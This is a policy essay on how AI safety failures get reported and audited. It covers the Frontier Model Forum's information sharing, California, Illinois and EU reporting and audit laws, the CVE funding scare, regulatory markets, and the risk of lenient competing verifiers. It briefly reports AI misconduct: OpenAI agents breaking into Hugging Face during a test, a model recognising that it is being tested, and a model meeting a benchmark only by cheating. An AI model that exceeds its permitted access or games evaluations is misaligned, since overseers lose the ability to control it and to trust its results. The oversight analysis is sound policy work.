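In March 2025, frontier developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, signed an agreement to share safety information in a closed exchange. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about dangerous capabilities, people trying to break into or manipulate models, and flaws such as jailbreaks. A company may use what it receives only for safety and security.

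The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security weaknesses, and that this helped them improve their safeguards. So the Forum already does some of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, though only for its members. Neither document gives the number of reports members made, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies share their most embarrassing failures.

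Companies have the most reason to share information about a common opponent. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three rivals were using the Forum to detect customers who collect a model's answers to train a cheap imitation. According to one of its sources, US officials estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. A developer can warn its rivals about a copier without admitting a mistake, and may get a useful warning in return, whereas reporting a break-in by its own agents means admitting one. The Forum warns that sharing information loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

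In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a wider exchange called SAFE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, and no single company would control its findings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes them now. The proposal would make reporting easier, but a company could still read the resulting guidance without contributing anything.

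### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

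In the example, a $1 million penalty makes reporting worthwhile only if the company thinks the state has more than a 50% chance of discovering an unreported incident. If confidentiality removes the lost business and legal claims, a report costs $50,000 and the threshold falls to 5%. But confidentiality also keeps the details from the other 19 companies. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the combined, anonymized reports, which may show how often incidents happen but not which drug names to test.

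California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Mission Local reports that a state official told legislators the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, and explains that the duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

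OpenAI also notified European Union authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the nonprofit research group GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI wants compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

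The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with minor reports and discourage companies from exchanging early warnings. Its members would have to comply, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the concern about volume is reasonable. The events of 2026 count against relying on voluntary sharing alone. The Forum's agreement had been in force for more than a year when the break-in happened, and several developers still had similar incidents they had not noticed or disclosed.

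Governments have started to move towards GovAI's position. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot that would include near misses, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He noted that businesses and governments using AI see failures that developers do not. In November California's governor released recommendations that include wider incident reporting, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

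### The list that software security depends on

Software security has bug bounties, private testing firms and a large insurance market, which can all refer to flaws by the same public numbers. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme began in 1999 and gives each reported flaw its own number. If a hospital's security scanner finds a flaw and the software's maker has issued a repair, the hospital's staff can use the number to match the two. Without a common list, each security firm would have to match its own names for flaws with everyone else's.

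Private companies do much of the work of assigning CVE numbers, which identify known software vulnerabilities. The security firm Rapid7 is one of many organisations that can assign them (Rapid7, 2025). But the nonprofit MITRE runs the central system, and the US Department of Homeland Security has traditionally paid for it each year, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

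On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, granted an 11-month extension hours before the contract expired, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* values the contract at $57.8 million.

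The service never stopped, so the episode does not show what security companies would have done if it had. They had a lot to lose and might have paid to keep the list going. Government funding had given them little reason to offer earlier. Still, an industry with many profitable companies had relied on the list for 25 years while its central system depended on one government contract.

Public funding has not removed the uncertainty. CISA later said it would keep paying after the 11 months, but even the programme's board could not see the new contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 supporters were planning an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law.

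The work of maintaining the CVE list is also growing. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* cites a forecast that about 96,000 entries will be added in 2026, partly because AI models have become good at finding flaws. Private spending on finding flaws therefore adds to this publicly funded work.

### What private buyers will pay for

A company will pay for information about failures if it can act on that information and keep most of the benefit, as a developer can with a bug bounty. Rivals will trade such information if each has something to offer and none loses much by sharing it. An open incident record gives its readers the same benefit whether or not they help pay for it.

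The AI Incident Database has offered paying sponsors early and guaranteed access to its data, joint branding and direct input into how the database develops. The first sponsors are to be AI safety and compliance firms, in a one-year trial led by one of them, Trustible. An insurer might pay for early access because learning about a new fault a month before its rivals would let it adjust its prices first. But the longer everyone else has to wait, the less useful the public record becomes. A sponsor that sells tools for certain risks also has a reason to steer the database towards those risks. Charging all readers would raise more money, but volunteers might be less willing to contribute reports that the database would then sell.

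Sponsors can pay for servers and for people to sort the reports, but they cannot make a company reveal a failure that only its own staff have seen. In the example, even if the record were generously funded, the company with the drug-name fault would still face a $500,000 cost for reporting it, so it would stay silent.

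## Licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

A company's reasons for staying silent about its AI agent's mistakes are also reasons to avoid an auditor who might publish them. A government can require the company to hire an auditor, and it can also decide who is qualified to be one. In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits of the largest AI developers but didn't set who may do them, while California passed two laws about who may verify or audit AI but didn't require audits.

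### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic want governments to do both. In the regulatory market they propose, companies must hire private regulators, and the government regulates those regulators. Hadfield and Clark first published the proposal in December 2019 and revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026).

The government might first set an outcome for clinical AI agents, such as no more than one fatal error in 100,000 consultations. An outcome can also be a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that exclude one group without justification. Private firms would then apply for licences and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.

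Next, every vendor of a clinical agent has to choose a licensed private regulator and pay for its services. The regulator can write rules, check that the vendor follows them and penalise violations. It might also run software that examines a sample of the agent's notes every day. The government audits the private regulators, and one whose clients keep missing the target can lose its licence.

One private regulator might insist that a doctor approve every prescription, while another uses software to catch the dangerous ones. If both keep fatal errors below the limit, the vendor can pick whichever costs it less. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in new ways of supervising AI, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves.

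Hadfield and Clark want an alternative to the usual approach, in which governments pass general laws and leave the technical details to standards bodies. Most experts on these bodies' committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. That did little harm for standards on screw threads, but whether a hiring tool is fair is a political question. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets the business decide what they mean. The public also cannot easily check such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read fourteen of them, under a licence that forbids sharing.

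The proposal gives the political choices back to the government, if the government can state them precisely enough. If it asks only for "fair" hiring tools, the private regulators will have to decide what counts as fair while their clients are paying them.

### Fathom's voluntary version

In June 2025 Fathom proposed a similar market in which the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits, as Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

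According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the California bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so how much this presumption helped developers would have depended on how much extra evidence judges demanded.

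If a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages and the presumption would reduce that by a quarter, a certificate is worth $10 million a year to it, even if no customer has asked for one. This could get the market started without forcing anyone to buy a certificate.

But the $10 million comes from people the model has injured. The scheme makes the public better off only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for the developer's weaker incentive to be careful. The protection is most valuable to the companies that expect the most lawsuits, so they have a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. And if courts would not hold a developer liable for a criminal's attack, the protection gives it no reason to buy the misuse audit.

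The two proposals also give private regulators different powers. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a regulator could fine a client and still keep its business. Scholl points out that Fathom's verifiers could punish a client only by giving up its fees.

### Two California laws

California removed the presumption before SB 813 became law. Fathom sponsored the bill, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

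*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. The agency must consider the auditor's technical expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

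The law does not tell the agency to set safety outcomes, which is the first step of a regulatory market. California will judge an IVO by its expertise and conduct, so the IVO could keep its status even if the products it approved caused more accidents than others.

Nobody has to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The legal benefit of hiring one is now small. In a lawsuit, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This might help a careful developer persuade a jury, but much less than a presumption would, and a critical report could help the other side.

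The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, meaning one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A test of how accurately an agent transcribes consultations would usually not count as a covered audit.

Applicants list their certifications and describe their methods, but they need not pass an examination, and the state expressly does not endorse them. A hospital therefore learns less about an auditor from the register than a patient learns about a doctor from a medical licence. The register's rules of conduct may be more useful. An auditor cannot assess a system it helped build, and its staff cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The auditor must also disclose in its report any important evidence it did not receive.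 The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond.

AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report it receives, so a hospital that wants to see the result still has to persuade the vendor to show it.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The recommendations he released that month do not by themselves require a developer to hire anyone.

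### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Three American states have frontier safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies need an audit every year from January 2028 if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

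The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements for a safety framework. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of models used inside the company. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so an audit may show that it followed its framework without showing whether the framework is adequate.

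The law does more to secure auditors' access. A developer has to admit an auditor even if it expects a damaging report. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read that material on the developer's premises, and can forbid copying or restrict note-taking.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but generally has to describe what it removed and why. The act gives the auditor no express right to dispute a redaction in public, whereas METR obtained that right from Anthropic.

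The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither company may have a "financial interest" in the other. It is unclear whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would count as one. Illinois does not license auditors, and the act sets no penalty for careless auditors. A developer that found its auditor too strict could hire another the following year.

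A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, paying the penalty would be cheaper. For Anthropic, $3 million was less than an hour's revenue in the first half of 2026. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

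### Federal, British and European measures

In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. IVOs are one of its main provisions, and Fathom helped draft it, as CNBC reports. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the two California laws, although OpenAI says it would prefer federal requirements.

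Their support could mean that they want a credible check on their rivals or expect the checks to be easy. A single federal system would also save them from meeting different rules in each state. Illinois has prepared for such a system and will let developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the Illinois act if the federal law requires at least equivalent audits.

The White House has so far relied on persuasion. In late September 2026 President Trump presented technology executives with a one-page accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". He called it "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty.

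The UK government has started with the assessors. In September 2025 it said it would convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance and describe the skills the work requires. The consortium would also work out what information each kind of assessor needs from its customers, and could later create a professional certificate or register, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. These measures may produce more and better assessors, but they give customers no new reason to hire them.

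The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks commit to using qualified, independent outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

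| Scheme | Who must buy | Who licenses | Who pays | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Companies the government chooses to regulate | Government | The regulated company | The private regulator can penalise the company and can lose its own licence |
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | State agency designates IVOs | The assessed company may pay | The agency can suspend or remove the IVO |
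| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | State agency registers auditors | The assessed company may pay | The agency can remove the auditor from the register |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody | The developer | The developer can owe up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody | Not settled | No legal penalty |
| UK roadmap | Nobody | Nobody yet | Customers, with some public money for new methods | No legal penalty |

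### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff to have those tools independently audited for racial and gender bias every year and to publish the results.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students examine the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law also left employers to judge whether their own tools were covered, and outsiders could not check those judgments.

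The published audits compared how often a tool selected people from different groups. The ratio was almost always above 0.8, and a lower ratio is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied on complaints but had received only two in about two years. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the right department.

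The law created some business for auditors, but much less than a lawmaker might have expected from a compulsory audit. Employers could decide they were exempt, and the city seldom checked.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. A company cannot easily dispute its revenue or how much computing power it used. Few developers qualify, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each had published a report, but judging the quality of the reports is much harder.

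### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that a market of competing verifiers will reward speed and low cost over safety. Developers will choose whichever licensed verifier asks the least of them, as banks chose among credit-rating agencies before 2008. A verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose clients to one that does not.

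Scholl doubts that customers will correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from AI would fall on people other than the buyer, so some buyers may see light testing as a sign that the developer has concentrated on useful features.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

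Supporters of licensing agree that verifiers face this temptation. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers could become dependent on large developers and start "rubber-stamping stuff". His remedy is a licence the government can revoke. Scholl replies that the penalties may come too late and be too small. The rating agencies also had government approval, and the auditor of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

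Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $6 million a year by being lenient, because more developers will choose it, and its licence is worth $30 million in future profits. Being lenient is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 20% a year.

If the government learns about lenient work only after a catastrophe, and catastrophes happen once in twenty years, the chance of exposure in any year is at most 5%. Leniency then costs the verifier an average of at most $1.5 million a year and earns it $6 million, so Scholl is right. If the government repeats some of the verifier's tests and has a 25% chance each year of exposing leniency, the average cost rises to $7.5 million, which is more than the verifier gains, and the supporters are right.

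The government also has to be willing to remove verifiers. If only two serve the whole market, removing one could leave half the developers without a certificate. If officials therefore carry out the threat only half the time, the 25% chance falls to 12.5%, the expected loss falls to $3.75 million, and leniency becomes profitable again. Scholl notes that governments have been reluctant, for a similar reason, to let large accounting firms fail.

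Hadfield and Clark want the government to judge private regulators by outcomes, an approach that works best for frequent harms. Suppose one regulator's clients handle 10 million consultations a year. A limit of one fatal error per 100,000 consultations would allow them 100 a year. If a lenient regulator let the rate double, they would have 200, far more than bad luck could explain. The government could notice within a year, as long as hospitals recognised and reported the errors.

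Suppose the target is no more than one catastrophe per developer in 1,000 years, and a private regulator has five clients. If the clients just meet the target, there is about a 95% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If their risk is twice the target, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give the government almost no evidence about whether the private regulator was doing its job.

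Buyers' incentives also differ. Hospitals lose money when a clinical agent makes mistakes, so they may prefer a product checked by a strict verifier if they can tell which verifiers are strict. Competition could then push standards up. But few customers would pay more for a model because a strict verifier had tested its safeguards against being used to attack strangers.

A regulatory market is therefore a much better fit for clinical agents than for catastrophes. For catastrophes, the government would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, which requires many of the skills it hoped to find in the private sector. It could also assign verifiers at random instead of letting developers choose them. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true of a simple lottery, but the government could keep verifiers competing on accuracy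 by giving more assignments to those whose findings held up when others checked them.

### Too few auditors

A law can create demand for audits much faster than anyone can train auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and six of its employees work inside Anthropic. If Illinois's law covered eight developers and each needed six auditors all year, the audits would take 48 people, roughly METR's entire full-time staff.

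An audit of a developer's framework might need fewer people than METR's work does, and accounting firms can supply some of them. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the necessary skills are split between traditional auditors, who know how to stay independent and weigh evidence, and AI researchers, who know how models fail. A team of only traditional auditors might confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without noticing that the model had recognised them as tests.

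When good auditors are scarce, a mandate can raise their fees or bring in worse auditors, as happened with ship cables. Buyers of AI audits would struggle to avoid the worse ones. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance company BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell who can do the work, since many people have impressive profiles but little experience.

Unclear liability also keeps auditors out of the market. If a model passes an audit and later causes a disaster, nobody knows how much of the blame a court would put on the auditor, and a small firm may decide not to take that risk. Fathom wants clearer rules and specialised insurance for auditors. But a law that protected auditors too much would remove one of the few reasons they have to be strict.

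### The advantage of being first

Licensing can also protect the firms that obtain licences first. Fathom reports that a large company that needs an AI evaluation usually calls one of a handful of well-known firms. An official list of licensed firms would help lesser-known ones if it showed that they were competent, but it could shut them out if joining were expensive.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the state charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split that bill equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with five employees might give up on covered audits. Fees could be lower, because the final version of the law may cost less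 to run and the state does not have to recover the full cost.

AB 1405 also makes compliance easier for licensed accountants. If they follow their profession's existing rules, the law treats them as meeting its independence rules. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them, and the AI register's staff receive only the findings. This spares accountants from following two similar sets of rules, but it gives accounting firms an advantage that has little to do with understanding AI.

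AI companies may also gain influence over the rules. The working groups under SB 813 must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know things that few officials do, and rivals can expose each other's excuses. But they share an interest in standards that their employers already meet. Hadfield and Clark see the same problem in existing standards bodies.

### Standards that come too early

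The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative said that objective standards for judging auditors did not yet exist, and that a register without them would encourage inconsistent audits and breed distrust. Assessors agree that standards are missing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define a good result.

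Writing the standards quickly could be worse than having none. For example, a law requiring extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 100 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol only if cheating counted as success. Lawmakers writing it a year earlier might not have thought to mention cheating.

The UK government postponed certifying assessors' methods partly for this reason. It feared that a certificate would suggest that experts agreed when they did not, and would make it harder for assessors to change their methods as they learned more. Certification can also be slow. Under an established scheme for security products, approval took an average of six months to a year, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model.

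Setting outcomes, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would avoid some of this, because a private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a new law. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them when technology changes.

Waiting for mature standards also has a drawback, since good standards depend on experience from real audits. Illinois avoids the wait by letting each developer write the document it will be audited against. The first reports will probably be hard to compare and may be too favorable to the developers, but lawmakers could learn from them which promises developers make, which ones auditors can check, and how often developers break them.
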